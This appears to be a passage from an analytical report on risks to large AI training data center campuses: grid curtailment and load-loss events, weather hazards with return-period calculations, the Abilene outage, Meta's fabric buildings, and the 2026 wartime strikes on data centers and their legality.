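Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, is partly an attempt to use this option. It covers customers with demand of 75 MW or more at one site, though the state's utility commission can lower that threshold. Most customers of that size that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their load during load shedding. In an emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves available through the market, it can also tell large customers to run their backup generators or reduce consumption, if those generators could carry much of their demand. A separate voluntary program pays large customers to cut demand before reserves run that low.

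The energy secretary can also order generators to run in an emergency under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, and the Department of Energy issued 20 such orders during Fern. The department's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Secure Texas Grid* (2026) announced one in force from 24 to 27 January. According to the advocacy group American Energy Alliance (2026), the department directed ERCOT to use backup generation at data centers and other large sites. ERCOT never declared an energy emergency during the storm and, according to its own report, it obtains such orders in advance and uses them when necessary.

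On 2 February, backup generators in Florida supplied about 300 MW under federal orders, and more than 100 local organisations took part, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms*. One large campus could supply several times as much. Skinner reports that NERC expects grid operators to seek the same authority over large customers this winter, as a last resort.

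Developers generally want firm supply, which the grid operator has to provide at all times except in a real emergency. Grid operators plan the network for the few hours when demand is highest, so they would find it much easier to connect customers whose power can be interrupted. Song and colleagues cite an analysis that the US grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new load, a tenth of its current peak, with curtailment of only 0.25%. For a campus, that is about 22 hours a year. A developer who accepts these interruptions in exchange for opening a month earlier would take 33 years to lose the computing time gained. PJM, which operates the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, has proposed this kind of exchange for large customers that don't bring their own power plants.

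The exchange suits training better than serving users, because curtailment can come in one long block instead of 22 scattered hours. If selling access to models earns $11 million an hour per gigawatt, a 48-hour interruption would cost about $530 million per gigawatt.

If a campus responds to an emergency by moving 1,000 MW of load from the grid to its own gas engines, the grid's electricity shortage eases but the gas shortage doesn't. The engines might burn more gas than an efficient power station would for the same electricity. In a storm like the one in 2021, a campus would help its neighbours much more by switching off its chips or burning stored diesel than by starting a gas plant. A law that requires a campus to leave the grid is therefore only a partial remedy when gas is short.

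Developers also benefit from the duty to disconnect, because the grid is less likely to collapse if its operator can quickly cut a gigawatt of demand. After a collapse, even a firm contract would not get them power from the grid.

### When data centers disconnect themselves

Data centers can also disconnect from the grid without being asked to. When lightning or a broken component causes a short circuit on a power line, the voltage nearby drops for a fraction of a second until automatic switches isolate the fault. Many data centers respond by switching to batteries and generators, which protects their servers but removes their load from the grid. A site's ability to stay connected through such a disturbance is called ride-through.

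On 10 July 2024 a protective device failed on a 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia, which has a very high concentration of data centers. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that automatic equipment tried several times to put the line back into service, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, and the grid's protection cleared each one correctly. In the same period about 1,500 MW of load, all of it at data centers, dropped off the grid.

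Some sites had controls that counted voltage dips and, after several in quick succession, switched the site to backup power until staff reconnected it to the grid by hand. Most of the lost load, about 1,260 MW, dropped off at the third dip and stayed off for hours, although no utility had disconnected any of the sites.

A sudden loss of load creates the opposite problem to the one in Texas, because power stations briefly produce more than customers use. Frequency rises as a result, and voltage rises because less power is flowing through the lines. If either goes too high, it can damage equipment or cause more disconnections. Planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for an equally large loss of demand. The 2024 event caused no serious harm. Frequency peaked at 60.047 cycles a second and took about four minutes to settle, while voltage reached 7% above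 normal before operators brought it down. The same loss would have moved the frequency further on a smaller grid, such as the one in Texas.

PJM reports that the same region lost about 3,800 MW of data center load on 22 July 2026, after a mechanical failure took a line out of service. It was the largest event of its kind that PJM had experienced, more than twice the size of the one in 2024. About 2,970 MW dropped off first, and the resulting rise in voltage led more data centers to switch to backup. PJM cut generation and restored the balance within nine minutes, inside the 30 minutes that NERC's standards allow, and the grid suffered no significant reliability problems.

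PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, blames data centers that are "too sensitive" and disconnect too early. Shalin Savalia, an Amazon engineer who designs data center power systems, disagrees in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. He attributes the 2024 losses to two uncoordinated protection schemes, one on the power line and one inside the data centers. The 2024 evidence favours him, because most of the load stayed connected through the first two voltage dips. The 2026 event fits Bernabeu's explanation better. PJM's preliminary account describes a single line failure and an almost immediate loss of nearly 3,000 MW, which better coordination alone would probably not have prevented.

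Such losses are becoming common. Savalia cites NERC's count of two data center losses above 1,000 MW in 2025 and many more above 100 MW. In September 2025 NERC issued an alert recommending practices for connecting large loads, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). In May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the alert sets out seven actions for grid companies because losses within seconds leave little or no time to respond. The companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but the actions are voluntary, according to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors*.

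Texas has required ride-through since 1 August 2026. Nationally, FERC has ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for data centers and similar loads by the end of December, but PJM doesn't expect minimum ride-through requirements until 2027. NERC's draft criteria would cover sites with as little as 20 MW of connected load, far below the size of a large training campus.

To comply, a data center has to stay connected during a disturbance and let it reach further into its electrical equipment than most current designs allow. A campus without battery backup has nothing to switch to, so the training run stops unless its servers can tolerate the voltage dip. Savalia writes that some sites need only new settings, others need design changes that take years, and some existing equipment can't ride through a fault.

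## Hurricanes, heat, cold and other natural hazards

Weather can shut down a campus by damaging its buildings or overwhelming its cooling, even if its grid connection and gas supply keep working. Engineers decide how severe an event a structure should withstand by choosing a return period, the average time between events of at least that severity. An event with a return period of 100 years has a 1% chance of happening in any one year.

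### Return periods

If the years are independent, the chance of at least one event with a return period of T years during n years is

1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ

A campus that runs for 15 years has about a 14% chance of being hit by at least one 1-in-100-year event. For a company with five such campuses whose risks are independent, the chance that at least one is hit in that period is about 53%. If one storm could reach all five, that chance would be lower, but the chance of several being hit together would be higher.

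Design standards use different return periods for different hazards, so a campus is much more likely to reach the limit of its cooling than the wind speed its walls are designed for. Under US building codes, the design wind for an ordinary building has a return period of about 700 years, which gives it a 2% chance of occurring in 15 years. Federal flood maps draw their main hazard zone around the 100-year flood. Data center designers commonly size cooling for the highest temperature expected in 20 years, which has a 54% chance of occurring in 15 years. Reaching that temperature doesn't necessarily cause an outage, because a spare chiller may cover the shortfall.

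The chance of an extreme event also rises with the number of hazards a site faces. A site built to withstand the 100-year event for each of four independent hazards has a 45% chance of experiencing at least one such event in 15 years.

These calculations assume that the designer knows what a 100-year event looks like. A 50-year weather record has a 61% chance of not containing one, so the designer has to extrapolate from milder events. The climate is also changing. In the Gumbel distribution, a common model of yearly maximum temperatures, the chance that a year's maximum exceeds a high level x is approximately

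P ≈ e^(−(x − μ)/β)

where μ is a typical yearly maximum and β measures how much the maximum varies between years. Suppose β is 1.5°C and warming raises μ by 1.5°C. P then grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The old 100-year temperature now returns every 37 years or so, and its chance of occurring in 15 years rises from 14% to 34%.

Past records can understate flood risk for similar reasons. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, which intensifies the heaviest rain. New roofs and roads, including those of the campus itself, also send rainwater into streams faster than the fields they replaced. Past records tend to overstate the risk of extreme cold, because warming makes a given low temperature rarer on average.

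### Hurricanes

A hurricane can damage a campus with wind, flood it, or cut the transmission lines that supply it. Wind pressure on a wall grows with the square of the wind's speed, so a storm whose winds slow from 240 to 120 km/h as it moves inland exerts a quarter of the pressure. Distance from the coast therefore protects buildings well, but it protects the power supply less because transmission lines may run for hundreds of kilometres through the worst of the storm.

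Meta is building its Hyperion campus in north-east Louisiana, roughly 300 kilometres from the Gulf coast. Hurricane Laura came ashore in the south-west of the state in August 2020 with winds of 240 km/h and knocked out every transmission line into the Lake Charles area. It was still a hurricane when it approached northern Louisiana. A year later, Hurricane Ida arrived with equally strong winds and disabled all eight transmission lines supplying New Orleans. Parts of the city were without power for more than a week.

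The failure of all eight lines during Ida is a good example of common-cause failure. If each line had an independent 10% chance of failing in such a storm, all eight would fail together once in 100 million storms, on average.

Both hurricanes did their worst damage far from Hyperion's site, so they are weak evidence of how a storm would affect its buildings. Storm surge can't reach a campus that far inland. More likely problems are a long grid outage, flooded or blocked roads, heavy rain, and the tornadoes that hurricanes often produce after landfall. Power stations close to a campus reduce its dependence on long transmission lines, as long as their fuel keeps arriving. Forecasters give several days' warning of a hurricane, which is enough time to fill fuel tanks, bring in repair crews and copy the latest checkpoint to another region.

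### Heat

Many liquid-cooled sites release heat through dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans. The heat that a dry cooler can remove is roughly proportional to the difference between the temperatures of the coolant and the outdoor air:

Q ∝ T_coolant − T_air

When the outdoor air warms from 35°C to 40°C, equipment that uses it to cool 45°C coolant removes about half as much heat, because the temperature difference falls from 10 degrees to 5. Chillers can keep the coolant below the outdoor temperature, but they need more electricity as the air gets hotter. The grid has the least spare capacity on the hot afternoons when the campus needs the most electricity for cooling, because air conditioning pushes demand towards its summer peak and gas turbines produce less power in hot, thinner air.

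Evaporative towers work better in hot, dry air but use a lot of water. Fortune (2026) cites an analysis in which 517 of 809 planned US data centers were in areas that had been under drought warnings in the past year. That count doesn't distinguish between cooling systems. Drought affects closed-loop sites much less, although they lack the advantage of evaporation on the hottest days.

The best-documented heat outages happened in London in July 2022, when temperatures passed 40°C and beat the previous UK record by more than 1.5°C. First Street, a climate-risk analytics firm, reports in *Climate risk in global data center markets* (2026) that cooling failures caused outages lasting several hours at Google and Oracle data centers. The heat exceeded what the cooling could handle but did no physical damage. These were cloud data centers serving customers directly, whereas the operator of a training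 campus has more freedom to slow its chips or switch some of them off as cooling weakens. In extreme heat, a training campus is therefore more likely to lose part of its capacity for an afternoon than all of it for a week.

### Cold and the Abilene outage

Cold air helps a campus shed heat, but it can also freeze the liquid in outdoor pipes and coolers. Freezing water expands and can burst pipes, and ice can block fans. Oracle (2026) compares the closed loops in its AI data centers to the cooling system of a car, which also needs protection from frost. A busy campus warms its own coolant, so the risk is greatest when pumps stop or many chips are idle, for example after a power failure or while a new building is starting up.

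In January 2026, winter weather shut down part of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Crusoe develops, Oracle leases and OpenAI uses. Accounts of the outage trace back to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (6 March 2026). The article, as republished by Insurance Journal (2026), cited unnamed people familiar with the incident, who said that buildings had gone offline for days because the weather affected some of the liquid cooling equipment. It also reported that reliability problems had strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe.

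The research firm Sightline Climate (2026) later dated the outage to January and wrote that the weather had damaged the cooling systems. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026) referred to "several" buildings, where Bloomberg had written only "buildings".

The outage may have stopped fewer buildings than "several" suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) quotes an Oracle post of 9 March that described two buildings as completely operational and the rest of the campus as still in progress. If the outage stopped those two, it removed about 206 MW of IT power, based on Epoch AI's estimates for the site. That is a quarter of what the campus will have when finished, and would be worth up to $7 million a day at the AI cloud revenue used earlier.

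Oracle and Crusoe told Bloomberg that their relationship was strong and the project was moving quickly. In its post, Oracle called recent reports about Abilene "false and incorrect". In the parts that Tom's Hardware quotes, Oracle defends the construction schedule and the wider agreement with OpenAI but doesn't mention the outage.

At an infrastructure conference that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a weather event at Abilene was "outside what we had planned for" and "brought things down for a little while", according to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. CNBC (2026) also reported the remark. Altman confirmed that weather stopped operations, but the claims about the cooling failure and the length of the stoppage still come only from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. He also said that OpenAI was training its next model at Abilene, but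 did not say whether the weather had interrupted a training run.

His explanation is puzzling if it refers to temperature alone, because Texas had a colder and longer storm in February 2021. Designers using local records should have known such cold was possible. The campus may have been designed to handle severe cold once finished and fully loaded, but not during construction, or ice or wind may have caused the trouble. Nobody involved has publicly given an engineering explanation.

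Sightline Climate points out that backup power is of little use if the cooling loop freezes, and argues that no real standard exists for liquid cooling at this scale. The claim about standards is probably too strong, since engineers have protected outdoor water systems from frost for decades, though rarely for so much new equipment at once. A second Oracle outage that month had a different cause. *Oracle Blames Power Outage for TikTok Glitches* (Lou, 2026) reports that a winter storm cut power at an unnamed Oracle data center and disrupted TikTok. Working backup power could have prevented that outage, but it would not have helped with a frozen pipe in Abilene.

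### Tornadoes, hail, flood and wildfire

Tornadoes are violent but narrow. If an area has λ tornadoes per square kilometre each year, each with a path of width w and length ℓ, the yearly chance that one touches a square site of width d is roughly

f ≈ λ(w + d)(ℓ + d)

Suppose an area has one strong tornado a year per 10,000 square kilometres, with a path 200 metres wide and 10 kilometres long. A building 100 metres across would be hit about once in 3,300 years, and a campus 2 kilometres across about once in 380 years. The campus is nearly nine times as likely to be hit, but the tornado would cross only a small part of it.

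Tornadoes can damage a site unevenly. In July 2023, one wrecked a warehouse at a Pfizer drug factory in Rocky Mount, North Carolina, but left the production lines largely intact, and Pfizer restarted production about ten weeks later. Operators get only minutes of warning before a tornado, so they can protect staff but have little time to prepare equipment.

Hail rarely threatens a concrete building, but it can break solar panels and dent the thin metal fins of outdoor coolers, which reduces airflow. In May 2019, a hailstorm in West Texas damaged more than half of the roughly 685,000 panels at the Midway solar farm. On a campus with long rows of outdoor cooling equipment, one storm can likewise damage many units at once, including the spares.

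Floodwater can ruin electrical equipment and isolate a site that stays dry. When Hurricane Sandy flooded Lower Manhattan in October 2012, water disabled the fuel pumps in the basement of a data center building at 75 Broad Street. Staff and customers of the hosting company Peer 1 carried diesel up 17 flights of stairs to keep a generator running. First Street reports that floods in Texas in 2025 damaged substations and transmission equipment and made data centers rely on generators for longer. It names no data center, so its account is better evidence about the grid than about any particular site.

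Wildfires can halt work at a campus without reaching it. Smoke clogs air filters, and utilities sometimes switch off power lines in dry, windy weather to keep them from starting fires. In October 2019, the California utility PG&E cut power to more than 700,000 customers in one such shutoff. Shutoffs can last for days, but the utility announces them in advance.

### What national risk studies measure

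*AI Meets Natural Hazard Risk* (Esparza, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the locations of 2,660 US data centers with maps of six natural hazards and with records of power outages from 2014 to 2022. The hazard data came from the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) National Risk Index, which estimates expected yearly losses and adjusts them for how well each community could cope. The study's unit of analysis was the census tract, a small area that typically holds a few thousand people.

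To find clusters, they used a statistic called the local Moran's I:

Iᵢ = zᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼzⱼ

Here zᵢ is how far the risk in tract i is above or below the national average, and the weights w identify its neighbours. A tract is a hot spot if it and its neighbours all have high risk and chance is an unlikely explanation. A cluster of low-risk tracts is a cold spot. Most of the remaining data centers are in places with no significant pattern.

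| Hazard | Data centers in hot spots | Data centers in cold spots |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 913 (34%) | 1,157 (43%) |
| Tornado | 793 (30%) | 713 (27%) |
| Earthquake | 765 (29%) | 439 (17%) |
| Wildfire | 275 (10%) | 1,187 (45%) |
| River flooding | 259 (10%) | 652 (25%) |
| Coastal flooding | 251 (9%) | 1,198 (45%) |

Another 502 data centers were in hot spots for the number of power outages, and 320 were in hot spots for how long outages lasted. Esparza and colleagues also combined the hurricane and outage data and found 265 data centers in places with high values for both. Their combined result for earthquakes and outages is less trustworthy because it repeats the earthquake-only counts exactly in every category, which is almost certainly an error.

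The study also scored counties in the cold spots as possible sites for new data centers. Koochiching County, Minnesota, which had no data centers, scored best. Its main town, International Falls, is one of the coldest in the United States outside Alaska, but the study doesn't count cold or heat as hazards. FEMA's index also partly reflects how many people and buildings a place already has. A sparsely populated county can therefore score well because there is little there to damage, which would no longer be true once a company built a $40 billion campus there.

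First Street studied 97 data center markets around the world and found that 79% of their capacity was in markets with elevated flood, wind or wildfire risk. It counts flood risk as elevated if more than 7.5% of a market's area floods to a depth of over 10 centimetres, and wind risk as elevated if average maximum winds exceed 55 mph (89 km/h). US codes require ordinary buildings to withstand much stronger winds than that, so wind in a market above the threshold may damage far more power lines than data centers. First Street also found that 54% of capacity faced chronic heat or drought, defined as at least 50 days a year above 90°F (32°C) or at least 15 consecutive weeks of drought.

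The share of capacity with elevated flood, wind or wildfire risk was 86% in the Americas, 60% in Asia-Pacific and 25% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. For heat and drought, the shares were 50%, 89% and 46%. These regional figures match First Street's two global totals only if the Americas hold about four-fifths of the capacity it counted, so the 79% total mostly reflects American markets.

First Street ranks the Carolinas fifth, Virginia sixth and Atlanta eighth for overall climate risk. London has the second-lowest risk of the 97 markets, although the heat outage First Street uses as an example happened there. The San Francisco Bay Area has the sixth-lowest, because the ranking leaves out earthquakes. First Street doesn't rank markets for cold either, so a reader of either study would have had no warning of the January outage at Abilene.

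A score for a county or market describes hazard and exposure across that area but includes very little about how vulnerable an individual site is. Two campuses in the same county get the same score even if one stands a metre above the 100-year flood level and the other a metre below it. The score also doesn't reflect whether pipes have frost protection, the spare chiller works, or two power lines follow the same valley. Insurers have started to want finer detail, and Verisk, which supplies them with risk data, now sells building-level information on more than 2,500 US data centers. Market scores are still useful for deciding where to send an engineer first.

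### Meta's tents in Ohio

Meta houses many of the AI chips at its Prometheus campus near Columbus, Ohio, in tent-like buildings that it calls "rapid deployment structures". Fast Company describes them as long structures of waterproof, puncture-resistant fabric on an aluminium frame. Each covers 125,000 square feet (about 11,600 square metres), according to figures from Cleanview founder Michael Thomas, reported by Futurism.

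Meta is housing AI servers in tents because they are faster to build. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he didn't want his staff to spend four years on concrete buildings. Tom's Hardware's *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers* puts the building time at about three months, compared with two to three years for the earlier buildings at the same site. Data Centre Magazine (2026) calls the design a calculated trade-off between speed and traditional redundancy.

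Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* lists 18 tents, of which four were operating on 31 August 2026. Epoch AI expected twelve to be running by the end of November. Its figures imply about 26 MW of IT power in each tent, so twelve would account for 46% of the campus's IT power. Each tent and its contents are worth about $1 billion by Epoch AI's general rule for costs.

A rough calculation shows why Meta might accept much more risk to open sooner. Opening a 26 MW building 21 months earlier is worth about $450 million at AI cloud revenue of $10 billion a year per gigawatt. If the chips last five years, that gain would offset an additional 9% chance each year of losing the whole $1 billion. The hypothetical tornado rate above gives a much smaller chance, even for an entire campus. However, the calculation overstates the benefit of the tents because it counts revenue instead of profit and assumes that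 Meta had nowhere else to put the chips. It also leaves out the safety of the people inside.

Meta's *Fast Solutions, Lasting Impact* (2025), which discusses the company's fabric buildings without naming a site, says they are more likely to fail than traditional data centers. It describes two serious power equipment failures at conventional sites, in 2022 and 2023, in which no server lost power because a second supply took over. It says failures that severe would be catastrophic for the fabric buildings, which don't have the same duplication. Meta manages this risk mostly through software. It places the most important services in more dependable buildings, limits how much can fail together, and designs its systems so that work can move elsewhere.

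That evidence concerns the power supply, not the fabric. Zuckerberg calls the tents "weatherproof" and Fast Company calls them "hurricane-proof", but neither word is a design standard. An engineer would need to know the wind speed, snow load and hailstone size the tents can withstand, and how often weather in central Ohio reaches each of those limits. Hurricanes rarely reach Ohio at full strength, so tornadoes, thunderstorm winds and heavy snow are more relevant tests.

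## Data centers as targets in war

According to *Clouds of war* (2026), an article from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, no state is documented to have deliberately struck commercial data centers in a military operation before March 2026. By mid-October there had been three such campaigns: Iran struck Amazon sites in the Gulf, Russia struck data centers in Ukraine, and Ukraine struck three of the six large data centers of Yandex, Russia's leading internet company. None of the sites was a giant training campus, but these strikes are the best available evidence of what military attack does to a data center.

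### When a data center is a lawful target

Under the law of armed conflict, an army may attack an object only if it is a military objective. The definition comes from a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and states outside the treaty accept it too. It has two conditions, and an object must meet both:

1. By its nature, location, purpose or use, the object makes an effective contribution to military action.
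2. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Whether a commercial data center is a lawful target usually depends on its present use or its purpose, meaning its intended future use, because it isn't military by nature. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in this law, explains in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that purpose requires reliable evidence of intended military use, not just a possibility. An attacker also has to judge each object separately. Davit Khachatryan applies this rule to Ukraine's strikes on a Russian online retailer in the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026), concluding that a particular warehouse can be a military objective but a company can't. By the same reasoning, Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon don't make every Amazon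 building a target. The building itself has to serve the armed forces, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

A building that handles hospital records, a bank's payments and an army's intelligence analysis is probably a military objective, even if 95% of its work is civilian, because the army's work contributes to military action and stopping it would offer an advantage. Most lawyers would treat the whole building as the objective. Schmitt holds a minority view that if an attacker can identify and hit only the military part, the rest remains civilian. An article on dual-purpose objects from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, goes further and assesses the building, the servers and the data separately. These distinctions matter less in a physical attack, because a fire usually spreads beyond one customer's servers.

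The proportionality test still gives a military objective some protection. An attack is unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries and damage that are excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law sets no numerical threshold. The United States and Israel don't count damage to the civilian parts of an indivisible military objective, so they would exclude a bank's servers in a shared data center. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would include them. On either view, the attacker must consider patients who are likely to die because a hospital loses its records. Inconvenience doesn't count, so locking bank customers out of their accounts matters only if it leads to something like severe hunger. Lawyers haven't settled whether losing a service counts as harm when it has no physical effects, or whether data is an "object".

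Just Security and UNIDIR also differ on how backups affect military advantage. Just Security's analysis of the Amazon strikes says that hitting a site still offers a definite advantage when copies of the military data exist elsewhere, but only a small one. A small advantage justifies less civilian harm. UNIDIR writes that the attacker must assess military advantage without regard to redundancy. The two positions are compatible if UNIDIR's rule applies only to deciding whether the site is a military objective. If it also applies to the proportionality test, it is hard to defend, because an attacker who expects the work to resume elsewhere within minutes gains very little.

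Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, take the strictest position, arguing that attacks on data centers are generally prohibited because a physical strike can't separate military from civilian data and the same site may support hospitals or water supplies. SMEX, a digital rights group, also holds that data centers should not be lawful targets. Moffet and Travers's argument is strong for a busy public cloud site but weaker for a building that does a lot of military work and provides few essential civilian services, since an attack on it could pass the proportionality test.

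According to Just Security's analysis, a training campus could become a military objective if it is training or updating a military system, or if there are firm plans for it to do so. Under this analysis, having trained a model in the past isn't enough, even if an army now uses the model. Hospitals and banks don't depend from minute to minute on a campus that only trains models, so if it did become a military objective, the proportionality test would protect it less than it would protect a cloud site.

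The United States also interprets "effective contribution" more broadly than most states. Its military manual includes industries that sustain a war economically. Schmitt and most other commentators reject this because almost any business would qualify. An enemy that adopted the American interpretation could argue that a campus earning more than $10 billion a year helps pay for the US war effort.

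Governments must also take feasible steps to protect civilians from attacks, which could mean keeping military and civilian computing in separate buildings. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) point out in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians once a war starts.

### The strikes of 2026

| Campaign | What was hit | What stopped | What survived |
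|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, from March | Amazon sites in the UAE and Bahrain | Banking, payment and delivery apps | Data with copies in other regions |
| Russia, from mid-September | About ten data centers in Kyiv in September alone | Internet access and television broadcasts | Services with backup sites, and state data held abroad |
| Ukraine, October | Three of Yandex's six large data centers | Email, payments, taxi apps and cloud customers' services | Most customer data and, according to Yandex, three supercomputers |

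#### Amazon in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran retaliated across the Gulf. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, perhaps by a strike on something nearby. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, "additional water damage" from fire suppression (Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*). Water can ruin servers that the blast and fire missed, so the area of a direct hit is a poor guide to the total loss.

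Amazon's sites in the UAE were still not working normally on 11 March. In April another strike disrupted its services in Bahrain. On 15 September Amazon told customers it could not restore data held only at two of the damaged sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

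Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said that the sites supported enemy military and intelligence activities. No public evidence shows whether they did. Iranian state television said the aim was to identify the sites' military role. Just Security's analysis rejects this justification because an attacker has to establish that role before striking. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, suggests other motives, such as harming America's Gulf allies and using up their air defences. Economic harm alone does not count as a military advantage under the law of war.

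Data centers in Iran came under attack too. Moffet and Travers write that US and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March, and that too little information is public to judge whether the strikes were lawful. A missile hit the data center of a state-run bank there on 11 March, according to an article from Georgia Tech.

Iran then widened its threats to the American technology industry. On 31 March, according to Georgia Tech, state media said Iran would target companies including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Oracle and Nvidia. The Modern War Institute at West Point says Iran declared eighteen companies legitimate military targets. On 2 April Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai, which the Modern War Institute also lists as damaged. Iran has also explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, a giant AI campus whose plans are now under review. In October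 Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed.

#### Data centers in Ukraine

Russia intensified its strikes on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications from mid-September. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, interpreted this as Russia looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine after setbacks on the battlefield, according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* (2026). Ukraine's prime minister said about ten data centers in Kyiv had been damaged, Hanna Pervak of Radio Svoboda reported.

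Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers on 23 September cut internet access for around 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, as Nelon (2026) reports in *Russian Strikes Hit Ukrainian Data Centers, Disrupting Internet for About 100,000 Households*. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026) describes two later strikes. On 25 September a strike damaged a Datagroup data center, but the company said that all its services kept running from backup sites. The next day a strike forced a Cosmonova data center to shut down, interrupting several television channels. The different outcomes suggest that backup sites prevented an outage at Datagroup, but the Cosmonova building may also simply have suffered more damage.

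Ukraine's most important state systems were less exposed because the government had moved them to American cloud providers in 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion. Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026), by researchers at Aalto University in Finland, adds that the country's largest bank reportedly did the same.

Russia's defence ministry said that the data centers processed intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces and provided them with internet access. Whether the buildings had a military use is the right legal question, but Russia would need evidence for each one. If the real purpose was to weaken the economy, the strikes had no lawful basis.

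#### Yandex in Russia

Ukraine first struck a Yandex data center on 8 October, at Sasovo, south-east of Moscow. It caught fire and shut down completely, but nobody was injured, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. Within a week Ukraine had also halted the Vladimir site and disabled several modules at Kaluga. It later hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building.

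The outages affected Yandex's email, file storage, payments and taxi services, and Meduza (2026) reports that some customers could not access their money. Other organisations that relied on Yandex's cloud also had problems, including St Petersburg's airport and blood sugar monitoring services for people with diabetes. Taxi and food orders failed in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. The Digital Economic Security Lab attributes the scale of the disruption partly to Russian law, which requires companies to keep Russians' personal data inside the country. Sanctions have also made foreign services hard to use, so many organisations depend on a few domestic companies.

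A month later Yandex said it had restored access to 97.16% of its cloud customers' data and could not recover the rest. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at up to roughly 100,000 terabytes. Yandex blamed severe equipment damage and the lack of any backups of the lost data on its platform. Customers who used its backup tools lost nothing.

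The struck sites also housed three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI models. In mid-October the Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set back Russian AI, because the machines use American chips that Russia can't easily replace. On 26 October Yandex said that all three were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). If that is true, the lasting damage to Russian AI training may be small, but Yandex has good reason to reassure its customers and investors.

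Ukraine described the strikes as a response to Russia's attacks. That would not make them lawful, because Additional Protocol I prohibits both countries from attacking civilian objects in reprisal. Ukraine would need to show that each data center it struck met the definition of a military objective, as Russia would for any it struck in Kyiv.

### Why spare sites failed together

Cloud companies divide the world into regions and each region into availability zones. A zone is a group of one or more data centers with its own power and cooling. The zones in a region are usually tens of kilometres apart, which is far enough for a fire or a local flood to affect only one and close enough for copies of data in different zones to stay up to date with almost no delay. A service that runs in two zones can therefore keep running if either fails.

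This protection depends on zones failing independently. Suppose each zone has a 1% chance per year of an accident that destroys its data. A customer with copies in two zones loses both with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or once in 10,000 years. Now add a 1% chance per year of a war in which each zone has a 50% chance of destruction. The war adds

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025

or once in 400 years, which is 25 times the risk from accidents. A third copy in the same region reduces the accident risk a hundredfold but only halves the war risk. If the third copy is on another continent, where it faces only accidents, the war risk also falls a hundredfold, to once in 40,000 years.

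Amazon's experience fits this pattern. The damage affected more than one availability zone (AZ) and, in the company's words, "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Data with copies in other regions survived. The losses at Yandex are weaker evidence about zones, because the affected customers had no backup on the platform.

War also makes recovery less predictable. After an ordinary fire, engineers can repair one site while the others carry its load, and a second fire the same week is very unlikely. By contrast, Yandex lost capacity at three sites within about a week, and Amazon's operations in Bahrain came under attack again a month after they were first damaged. An operator with enough spare servers and staff for one accident may have to divide them between several damaged sites, some of which may still be in danger.

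### What carries over to a training campus

Like the sites in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia, training campuses are large, immobile and hard to hide. UNIDIR notes that operators don't design commercial data centers to withstand military threats. Fire, water and power loss would harm AI servers at least as much as ordinary ones, and the AI servers in a building cost far more. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a building with 100 MW of IT power is worth about $3.8 billion, including its contents.

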